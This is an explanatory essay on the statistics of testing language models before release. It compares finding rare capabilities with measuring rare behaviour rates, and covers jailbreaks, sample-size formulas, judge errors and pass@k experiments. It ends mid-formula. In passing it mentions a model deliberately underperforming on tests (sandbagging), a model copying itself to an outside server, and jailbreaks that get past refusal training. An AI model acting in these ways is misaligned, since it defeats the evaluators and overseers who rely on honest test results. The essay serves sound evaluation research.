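# Do rare AI capabilities escape pre-release testing for the same reason as rare AI behaviours?

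## The claimed difference between finding rare capabilities and measuring rare behaviour

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test each model before release. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find security holes in software. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as how often it gives a dangerous answer. Both kinds of test are small compared with public use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

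Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability one in a million per output. A developer who draws 100,000 test outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095). Over a billion outputs after release, the model will produce about 1,000. The sampling gap is the difference between the number of outputs tested before release and the number produced afterwards. It would remain even if the test inputs matched real ones perfectly, so Jones and colleagues treat it separately from distribution shift, where users send kinds of queries that the testers did not.

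Some evaluators think this gap matters much less for capabilities than for behaviour, because a tester can try a task many times and needs only one success. Others reply that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and tools, so they miss capabilities too.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can achieve under some feasible prompt, tool set-up or number of attempts. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under a stated distribution of inputs. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes nearly the same distinction in its textbook between what a model can do when directed and what it prioritises by default. Elicitation means trying to bring out a capability or behaviour through prompting, repeated sampling, further training (fine-tuning) or a scaffold. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts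 or a working procedure.

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a 2024 working document, repeats a stock example from the evaluation group Apollo Research. When asked for discriminatory text, GPT-3.5 would usually refuse politely. But users showed that it could write such text by using jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what it was trained to refuse. The model therefore had the capability to write discriminatory text and a propensity not to.

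Other cases are harder to classify. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells developers to look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities. The law firm BCLP says the Code's list of propensities includes "lack of performance reliability". But on most benchmarks, a model that solves a task nine times in ten is simply less capable than one that solves it every time. Researchers have also classified the same things in opposite ways. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, count safe behaviour across many prompts as a capability, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats the capacity to generate toxic content in much the same way. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* instead suggests that a capability test could be a propensity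 test that compares two behaviours, succeeding and failing.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalise that last idea in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never lowers this probability. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between b₁ and b₂. In their example, a system must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even if it can count perfectly, a slight preference for red can make it fail. If b₂ goes to infinity,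 so that too much of the trait does no harm, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

This is a useful way to score a tendency, but it does not settle what happens when an event is rare. For rare events, whether a claim is about a rate or about what the model can do at all matters more than whether it is labelled a capability or a propensity. *Position* (2025), a paper on rival theories of capability, notes that classical test theory reports average performance. An average score is a rate over a set of questions, and an evaluator estimates it as they would any propensity. The supposed advantage of capabilities applies only to the narrower question of whether the model can do the task at all.

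### The argument from a single success

One example is enough to prove that a model can do something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system completes a task, such as identifying a class of software vulnerabilities, this "conclusively establishes" the capability. The result is a lower bound on what the system can do.

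The security company Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies the point to attackers, who often need to succeed only once and can make many attempts. At a 1% success rate, which suggests weak ability, 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker can afford that many if each attempt is cheap. An evaluator can pay for the same number before release, so rarity makes the capability more expensive to find but does not hide it.

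Someone testing whether a model *can* do something may also choose the conditions. They may use any prompt, supply worked examples, add tools, or fine-tune the model on the task. When someone measures a propensity, every departure from the way people will really use the model risks changing the rate, and before release nobody has a full record of that use. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* says that capability tests often push a model to its limits, while propensity tests usually observe it under "neutral" conditions. Barnett and Thiergart also regard propensities as the harder problem, because good behaviour in testing doesn't show what a system will do in situations unlike the test.

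The strongest version of the argument covers failed attempts to elicit a capability as well as successful ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that a developer use a red team, a group hired to attack the model, to stand in for the people who might misuse it. If the red team has more labour and skill than those attackers and still fails, the attackers will probably fail too. The post's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. On this view, the evaluator has to search better than the adversary but doesn't have to try every possible prompt.

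A single success is not quite conclusive. On a multiple-choice test it may be a guess, and the evaluator has to recognise it as a success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that an evaluation can certify only distinctions the evaluator can draw, however hard it pushes the model. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that success in a controlled test may also fail to carry over to messier work outside it. These limits do not undo the argument where success is easy to check, as when a program has to break into a test server.

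### The objection that nobody can search every prompt

When an evaluator finds nothing, it is hard to conclude that the model lacks the capability, because that claim covers every feasible prompt, tool and scaffold, and testers will have tried very few of them. Barnett and Thiergart argue without qualification that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best. A later scaffold, fine-tuning or a new way of interacting with the model might turn failure into success. In one case they cite, a new scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from exploiting 5% of a set of memory bugs to 71% on a single attempt.

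They add that even testing each skill separately could miss a dangerous capability, because a model may learn from material placed in its prompt. A model that falls short on parts of a dangerous task could therefore acquire what it lacks during use.

METR, which tests how well models work autonomously, made the same admission about its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model surpassed the best public model METR had already tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason: testers who can only send prompts and read answers cannot efficiently cover the space of inputs by sampling alone, so their results depend on which elicitation techniques they happened to use.

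Wu and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They consider a model that fails on only M of 2ⁿ possible tasks. For a broad class of models, no test that makes far fewer than 2ⁿ/M queries can reliably tell this model from a perfect one, because all the failures may be among the untested tasks. With n = 40 and M = 1,000, 2ⁿ/M is about a billion. Their proof concerns hidden errors, but the same reasoning applies to a model that looks incapable yet succeeds on a few untested tasks.

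The same paper contains a result that counts against the simple version of the asymmetry. If the distribution of inputs is fixed and known, random sampling from it can certify a model's *average* performance to a chosen precision, whatever the model is like inside. Finite testing can therefore establish a rate under known conditions, but it generally cannot establish that a model is incapable of something. Measuring a propensity is harder than finding one success, but in this respect easier than proving that no success is possible. This comparison breaks down in practice because the input distribution is not known.

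The scope of the objection depends on whose abilities matter. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can get a model to do, and that evaluations could in principle assess this risk if evaluators outperformed attackers, which is close to Redwood Research's proposal. But Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or elicit too little, and they doubt that evaluators can match a state with large resources. Redwood Research limits its own claim to a deployment in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, since no red team can match the work of the whole machine-learning research community over the following years. It proposes repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the model remains on the developer's servers, because once outsiders have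 a copy, the developer cannot withdraw the model, whatever later tests find.

The Code of Practice adopts a similar standard. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to both the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. Developers must therefore keep up with current techniques, but the Code cannot require them to anticipate techniques that nobody has invented.

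### Rare outputs and rare inputs

An event can be rare because a model seldom produces it in response to ordinary inputs, or because the inputs that reliably produce it are rare. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the two.

The two differ in what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, p(x), which is the probability that one sampled output to a fixed query x shows the target behaviour. The overall rate of the behaviour is the average of p(x) over the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the model receives in real use. Very different models can have the same average. For example, one model might have p(x) equal to one in a million for every query, while another has p(x) equal to 1 for one query in a million and 0 for the rest. Each will produce about 1,000 bad outputs in a billion uses. A tester who draws 100,000 queries at random from real traffic and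 samples one output for each has the same 10% chance of seeing a bad output from either model.

Repeated sampling distinguishes the two models. If a tester draws a million outputs to a single everyday query, the model with evenly spread risk has about a 63% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The model with one bad query in a million will almost certainly not show it, and a billion more draws from the same harmless query would not help, because the tester needs a different query.

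Real models show both patterns. When Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to queries that a model mostly refused, some queries eventually yielded useful instructions for making a dangerous substance, and many had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero. They also found that risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A developer who samples only one response to each query can miss either pattern.

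This narrows the argument from a single success. Many attempts at the same task will uncover a rare output, whether it is a working exploit or a threat against the user, so repetition helps in testing for behaviours as well as capabilities. When the input is rare, the capability tester's advantage is the freedom to use any prompt, including ones no ordinary user would write, but this helps only if the tester has some idea of which prompt to write.

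### Prompting techniques, scaffolds and jailbreaks

People who doubt that capabilities escape the problem usually point to better ways of prompting, better scaffolds and new jailbreaks discovered after release. Some of these discoveries support the objection more strongly than others.

A new prompting technique or scaffold can reveal ability that nobody had measured. A model that fails a task however often testers repeat their usual prompt may succeed at the first attempt with the new method. That success is an ordinary output to an input that testers never tried, and the objection applies to it in full. The input may also stop being rare, since thousands of users can copy it within days of its publication, and a test based on earlier traffic will not have included it.

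A jailbreak usually exposes a propensity rather than an unknown capability. Developers can test a model's capabilities on a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training. If that version explains how to make a toxin, the developer knows that the capability exists. If a user later gets the same explanation from the public version with an odd prompt, the user has found a rare input on which the refusal fails. This does not show that the capability test missed anything.

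That reasoning assumes that the evaluator had a helpful-only model, which outside evaluators may not have. Those who receive no access before release must test the commercial product, and Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can conceal the limit of what the model can do. These evaluators may be unable to tell a refusal from an inability, and a jailbreak found months later may be their first evidence of the capability. The same can be true for readers of a developer's own report if it gives only results obtained with the safeguards on. Evaluators who do get early access may have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

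A developer with a helpful-only model can also underestimate its capabilities. Redwood Research lists several reasons the model might underperform. An aversion to harmful tasks may survive the training meant to remove it, though including some dangerous tasks in that training would probably fix this. The model may imitate how a person would do the task when another method would work better. It may also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). Removing refusals also doesn't improve a poor prompt. If a jailbreak happens to break a hard problem into steps the model can manage, it also works as a prompting technique, and a helpful-only model tested without those steps could have failed because it lacked them.

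## How many samples each question needs

Measuring how often an event happens takes more samples than seeing it once, but for rare events the difference is smaller than one would expect from the argument that a single success is enough to show a capability.

### One success or a measured rate

Suppose each output shows the event with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n outputs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

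n ≥ ln(20) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(20) is 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small.

To measure a rate, the tester divides the number of hits by n. The standard error of this estimate, which is the typical size of its error from chance alone, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, r. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − p) / (p r²).

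If r is 10% and an event's true rate is 1%, about two tests in three will give an estimate between 0.9% and 1.1%.

| Probability per output | Samples for a 95% chance of one success | Samples for a rate with r = 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 | 33 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 100 million | 33 |

The ratio stays the same however rare the event is, because p cancels out. Finding one success takes enough samples to expect about three, and measuring the rate to within a relative error of r takes enough to expect about 1/r², which is 100 when r is 10%. Measuring the rate therefore takes about 33 times as many samples, but that factor depends on wanting 10% precision. A developer who only wants to know whether a rate is nearer one in a million or one in 100,000 might accept an r of 50%. That takes enough samples to expect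 about four successes, only about a third more than finding one takes.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas for text that a model has memorised from its training data. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and counted how often it produced a near-copy of the rest. The true probability of a near-copy was about 1%. After 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to more than 10%, and the estimate took thousands of samples to settle.

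They also found a method that takes less computation and doesn't rely on sampling. They knew the text they were looking for and could read the model's probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they could search for likely near-copies and add up their probabilities. With about as much computation as 20 samples take, this gave a guaranteed lower bound equal to 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. But an evaluator can rarely do the same for a capability such as hacking, because nobody can write out the working exploits in advance.

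Some audits need more than one hit but not a precise rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, generated the next reply with a newer one, and looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident of catching only those that occurred in at least 0.00286% of cases, or about one in 35,000. If a single case had been enough, they could have caught kinds as rare as about one in 130,000 with the same sample and confidence level.

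### Making the event more common

A tester can reduce the number of samples far more by making the event less rare. If a better prompt raises p from one in a million to one in a hundred, the samples needed for one success fall from 3 million to 299. This 10,000-fold reduction is about 300 times as large as the reduction from needing one success instead of measuring a rate.

Changes of this size can come from ordinary rewording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely several open models were to give harmful answers to a fixed set of questions, then had another model paraphrase each question 25 times. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ with one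 paraphrase. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, a tester would need about 21 million samples for the original and about 2,100 for the paraphrase. This paraphrase raised the probability the most of the 25, so a typical one would make less difference, but none of them was designed as an attack.

A capability evaluation depends on the largest elicitation probability p(x) over all feasible inputs x, so a success with an unusual prompt is direct evidence that the model has the capability.

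A propensity is instead the average of p(x) over real use:

P = Σ w(x) · p(x),

where w(x) is the share of real use made up of input x. A tester who changes the prompts has replaced w(x) with weights of their own, and the sum is now a different quantity. Suppose 99.9% of requests are of an everyday kind that leads to bad behaviour one time in a million, and 0.1% are of an unusual kind that leads to it one time in a hundred. The overall rate is 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 100,000. Someone who tests only the unusual requests will find the behaviour quickly and measure a rate of 1%, which is about 900 times too high.

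The tester can correct for this by reweighting, which means giving each hit less weight the more its input was oversampled. In the example, multiplying the 1% by 0.001 recovers nearly all of the true rate. The tester must know how common the unusual requests are in real use, and reweighting can't account for kinds of request that the test left out. If the weights are known, though, someone measuring a propensity can also make rare events common in the test and so need far fewer samples.

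Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the choice of prompts. They generated artificial prompts from one model's internal word representations, then measured how often a target model ran on for at least 20,000 tokens. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the rate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own representations and 0.93% with prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. They treat these as measurements of two different things, because a model has a failure rate only relative to a set of prompts, and they don't offer either figure as an estimate of what users would see. They also note that automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that cause failures, can find severe failures but loses the information about how probable they are.

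### A trick that works nine times in ten

Suppose that after a model is released, a user discovers a prompting trick that lets the model solve a hard task 90% of the time. Whether testers could have found this ability before release without the trick depends on how often the model succeeds with an ordinary prompt.

If the ordinary prompt works 1% of the time, testers who run it 300 times and keep the best answer have about a 95% chance of finding the ability. The prompting trick makes the ability far more reliable and lets people use it with far fewer attempts, but testers could have found the ability by repeating the ordinary prompt.

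If the ordinary prompt has zero chance of working, 3 million attempts will fail just as 300 would, so the testers needed the trick or something like it.

A short test can't distinguish these two situations. If the ordinary prompt works 1% of the time, a test of 20 attempts will still produce no successes about 82% of the time. So when a report says that a model failed all 20 attempts, we still don't know whether more attempts would have been worthwhile.

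Repeating a question can be hopeless even when the probability is above zero. For the same question about gender, Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer. Seeing one by repetition would take about 600 billion samples. For the worst paraphrase, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, which reduces the number of samples to about 2,000. The lower probability is too small to check by direct sampling, so its exact value deserves little trust. The same arithmetic applies when the rare output is a solved task rather than a harmful answer.

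When repeating a prompt fails, a tester can use the same budget to try different prompts. If one in 1,000 of the prompts a tester might write contains the trick, a single attempt with a randomly chosen prompt succeeds with probability 0.001 × 0.9. Trying about 3,300 prompts once each gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The search for a rare input then follows the same formula as the search for a rare output. But if the trick depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, none of those prompts will contain it, however many the tester tries.

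### Possibility and frequency

Evaluators can ask whether something can ever happen, and how often it does, about capabilities and propensities alike.

| | Capability | Propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Can it ever happen? | Can the model write a working exploit with any feasible prompt, tools and number of attempts? About 3/p samples, under the best conditions the tester can find. | Would the model ever threaten a user? About 3/p samples, and the tester may search for prompts that make it likelier. |
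| How often does it happen? | What share of exploit tasks does the model complete with a given set-up? About (1 − p)/(p r²) samples, with the tasks and set-up held fixed. | In what share of real conversations does the model threaten a user? About (1 − p)/(p r²) samples of real use, or fewer if the tester can reweight. |

People who think capabilities are easier to test usually compare the top left cell of the table with the bottom right. Those cells differ in both respects, and the difference is smaller between cells in the same row.

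Reliability belongs in the bottom left. A company that wants a model to process invoices needs to know how often it gets them wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) treats this as a problem of estimating rare events. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million queries, and one that is right 99.999% of the time makes about ten. Measuring the second error rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 10 million queries. The paper's method instead learns which inputs are likely to cause errors, samples more of those, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. In the best reported example, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one type of question, the method needed about 156 times fewer queries for the same precision.

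The top right matters when a single event would be a disaster. For example, a developer wants to know whether a model would ever copy itself to an outside server, even without knowing how often. The developer can search for such behaviour with any prompt, just as they would for a capability. But Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find a case too rare to come up in practice, or miss the behaviour altogether if it explores the wrong kind of input. An attacker can reuse a strange prompt that draws out a capability once someone has found it, but a prompt that no user would write is weaker evidence of danger when the worry is that a behaviour might occur without anyone asking for it.

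### What a clean test rules out

If a test produces no hits, the first formula also gives an upper limit on the rate. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 outputs with no bad behaviour, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 33,000. A billion outputs could still include up to about 30,000 bad ones.

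It takes a much larger test to show that something probably won't happen even once. For the chance of at least one event in N outputs to be 5% or less, the probability per output, p, has to be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/(0.051/N), or about 58N, test outputs with no event. A deployment of a billion outputs would therefore need a test of about 58 billion.

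The same calculation gives a much more manageable number for a single attacker. Suppose an attacker can make 300 attempts at a task. To show that they have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 17,500 failed attempts, which is feasible if each attempt takes few resources. This is one advantage of testing for capabilities, because a tester can often make more attempts at a particular task than any one attacker will, but can't produce more outputs than all users combined. The advantage shrinks if thousands of attackers are trying, because their attempts add up. It also depends on the attacker using the same prompts and tools as the tester.

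Because of that last assumption, zero hits in n trials bounds the rate only for the mix of inputs that the trials came from. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 outputs from each of 100 random queries and sees no failures. The 100,000 outputs don't support an upper limit of one in 33,000 for real use, because a few queries may fail every time and the tester has sampled only 100 queries. By the rule of three, the tester can conclude only that such queries are probably less than 3% of the total.

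Sampling from real use avoids some of this, but only for uses that have already occurred. Williams and colleagues present their estimates as conditional on the conversations they sampled. They point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is a little under 10%). They also note that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on a new model's added abilities or tools, in which case even much better sampling of the same conversations would not be enough.

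### When the checker makes mistakes

All of these formulas assume there is a way to tell whether an output is a success. In large tests, the checker is usually another language model or an automated program. When the event is rare, even an accurate checker can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million outputs. If the real rate is one in a million, only about one of the flagged outputs will be genuine, and the measured rate will be about 1,000 times too high. If T is the share of real cases that the judge catches and F is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, the genuine share of flagged outputs is

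pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses this expression as an upper limit on the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts. The expression doesn't include the number of samples, so drawing more samples can't raise the limit.

Someone looking for a single success can deal with this by rechecking the flagged outputs. At a rate of one in a million, the 3 million samples needed for a 95% chance of success would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases. People could read 3,000 outputs, or run each supposed exploit to see if it works. Measuring the rate to within 10% would produce about 100,000 false alarms and 100 real cases. Instead of rechecking them all, the tester could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but would then need to know F very precisely. If F were really 0.101% and the tester assumed 0.1%, the error would be ten in a million, ten times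 the rate they were trying to measure.

Asking the same judge again doesn't always help either. A majority vote over several judgements removes most random mistakes, but it can make things worse if the judge tends to accept certain wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. Among the wrong answers, 60% are convincing enough to pass three times in four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. With one judgement per answer, about 56% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over very many judgements, the convincing wrong answers nearly always pass, and only 50% of accepted answers are correct.

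Judges also miss real cases. A judge that misses half of them at random doubles the number of samples needed, from 3/p to 6/p. If a judge can never recognise a certain kind of case, no number of samples will reveal it. Williams and colleagues say that catching deceptive behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning showing what it intends, which future models' reasoning may not do. They used the same judges before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if a judge makes the same mistakes both times, the rates can match and both be wrong.

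False successes become more of a problem the longer a tester has to search. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the model's real success rate, ε is the checker's false-positive rate and ρ is the share of answers that pass. If ε is 0.1% and one attempt in 300 passes, an accepted answer has about a 30% chance of being wrong. If only one attempt in 1,000 passes, false positives alone would account for nearly all the passes. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems for the paper, the share of false positives did rise with the number of attempts needed. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

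*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar effect in programming, where code can pass its tests and still contain subtle bugs. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving the harder ones, where false positives were more likely. Once the researchers penalised wrong answers, further attempts soon brought little benefit and then did harm. Both results apply to the search for rare capabilities, because testers make the most attempts on tasks that models rarely solve.

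Guessing causes the same problem even when the checker is perfect. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. In ten independent tries, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A tester who counted any success in ten tries would conclude that the model knew almost all the answers. One success proves a capability only if luck was very unlikely to produce it over the whole search. If a blind guess had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a working exploit, a million guesses would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing one, so a success within a million attempts would be strong evidence of skill.

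### One success in 8,000

If a model solves a task once in 8,000 attempts on average, a user would need about 24,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether the model counts as capable of the task depends on whether the user can make that many attempts and recognise a success.

A successful break-in to a test server is easy to recognise, so a script can run attempts until one gets in. If each attempt costs a cent, 24,000 attempts cost $240, and an attacker with the script has the capability for practical purposes. If each attempt takes an expensive agent an hour, an attacker with the same success rate may not be able to afford enough attempts.

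A chemical procedure, however, can take a week to test in a laboratory. A user with 8,000 plausible answers, of which about one is right, has no quick way to find it and only about a one-in-8,000 chance of picking it at random. An evaluator who already has the correct answer can spot the match among the 8,000 at once, and may then credit the model with an ability that the user can't exploit.

The user also cannot rely on choosing the most common answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many problems, some samples were correct but these were rare. A majority vote tends to discard rare correct answers because wrong ones outnumber them.

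Many cases fall in between. Suppose one of 8,000 attempts is right, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. That leaves about 81 candidates. Someone who can test them all will find the right answer, while someone who can test only two has about a 2% chance. An expert who can spot bad answers by reading them might get useful help from a model that gives a novice almost none. An evaluator who reports a rare success therefore needs to say who could have recognised it and what resources they would need.

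## Experiments that sample the same task many times

Researchers have measured how many more tasks a model can solve when it gets many attempts at each one. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@100 would be to make 100 attempts at each task and note whether any of them worked. This gives a single yes or no per task, so the result depends heavily on luck. The standard estimator, which *Large Language Monkeys* uses, gets more out of the same kind of data. The researcher makes N attempts at each task, where N is at least k, and counts the successes, C. The estimate for that task is

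pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten, and 126 of them leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 50%.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − C/N)^k, which takes C/N as the success rate, gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if a task's true success rate is 10%, five attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success, but the simpler formula gives 35% on average when C/N comes from ten attempts.

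The unbiased estimator can't estimate pass@1,000 from 100 attempts per task. If every attempt at a task fails, it gives zero for every k, even though the real probability of success may be small but not zero.

A companion measure of reliability, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared the two measures by running coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, which is the relevant figure for someone who can check the results and retry. For someone who needs every attempt to work, the relevant figure is only 15.5%, the share it solved all five times.

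Most published scores come from a single run. When Bjarnason and colleagues did ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. If a new scaffold appears to add two points after one run, the gain may therefore be due entirely to chance.

### Coding and mathematics results from 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* is the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each task, using the same prompt and settings every time. They sampled only 250 attempts per problem for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported by users of open-source software, because each attempt was a whole session of an agent searching and editing code.

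| Model | Tasks | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The models are old, but the size of the gains still matters for testing. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming problems with a single attempt at each. With ten attempts it could have solved at most 0.2%, which on a benchmark of this size usually means none. A tester who stopped there would probably have reported that the model couldn't do competitive programming, yet it could solve about 7% of the problems given enough attempts.

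The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, a result that is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, after 10,000 failures on a problem, a model's success rate on it is probably below about 0.03%. The researchers suspect that these models saw too little code in training. They also note that a model that gives every possible sequence of words some probability would eventually solve every problem, so the practical question is whether it succeeds within a feasible number of attempts.

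Several attempts by a cheap model could also beat a single attempt by a better one. In the same scaffold, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. An attacker with little money might therefore get more from a weak model than its single-attempt score suggests, if a script can check the results.

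Without such a check, most of the gain disappears. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of the problems correctly at least once in 100 attempts and 98.44% in 10,000. When the researchers had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

Some of the checks were faulty. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems have tests that can pass a solution on one run and fail it on another, so a wrong solution may eventually pass by luck. The researchers repeated the analysis without these problems and got similar results. In CodeContests, the tests can reject correct solutions, which would hide some real successes. Of 122 problems that came with Python reference solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests.

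Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH needs more caution because the researchers graded answers only by their final result, and a very small model with 10,000 attempts may reach some results by guessing. They read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers and found over 90% valid, but those came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on easier school problems.

### Why the average improves so slowly

Gemma-2B's average success rate on CodeContests was 0.02%. If every problem had that success rate, the model would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 attempts at each, but it solved only 7.1%. Its successes must have come mostly from a few problems, with success rates on the rest far below the average.

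The coding agent built on DeepSWE-preview also solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the agent would solve about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out how these differences affect the results. For a single task with success probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, since each additional attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The failure rate averaged over a benchmark, however, often falls as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This decline is much slower, because it takes a doubling of the number of attempts to multiply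 the failure rate by the same factor again.

Failures that fall exponentially on each task can produce a power law across many tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 10% per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. Ten attempts at each task solve most of the first group, 100 solve nearly all of the first and most of the second, and 1,000 solve nearly all of the first two and most of the third. Failures fall exponentially within each group, but every tenfold increase in attempts only about halves the share of all tasks still unsolved, which is a power law with b equal to about 0.3.

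The general version depends on the tasks with success rates near zero. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks with success rate p is C · p^(b−1), where C is now a constant. The share with p below 1/k is then (C/b) · k^(−b), which already has the right shape. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the exact result,

−log(pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b) for large k,

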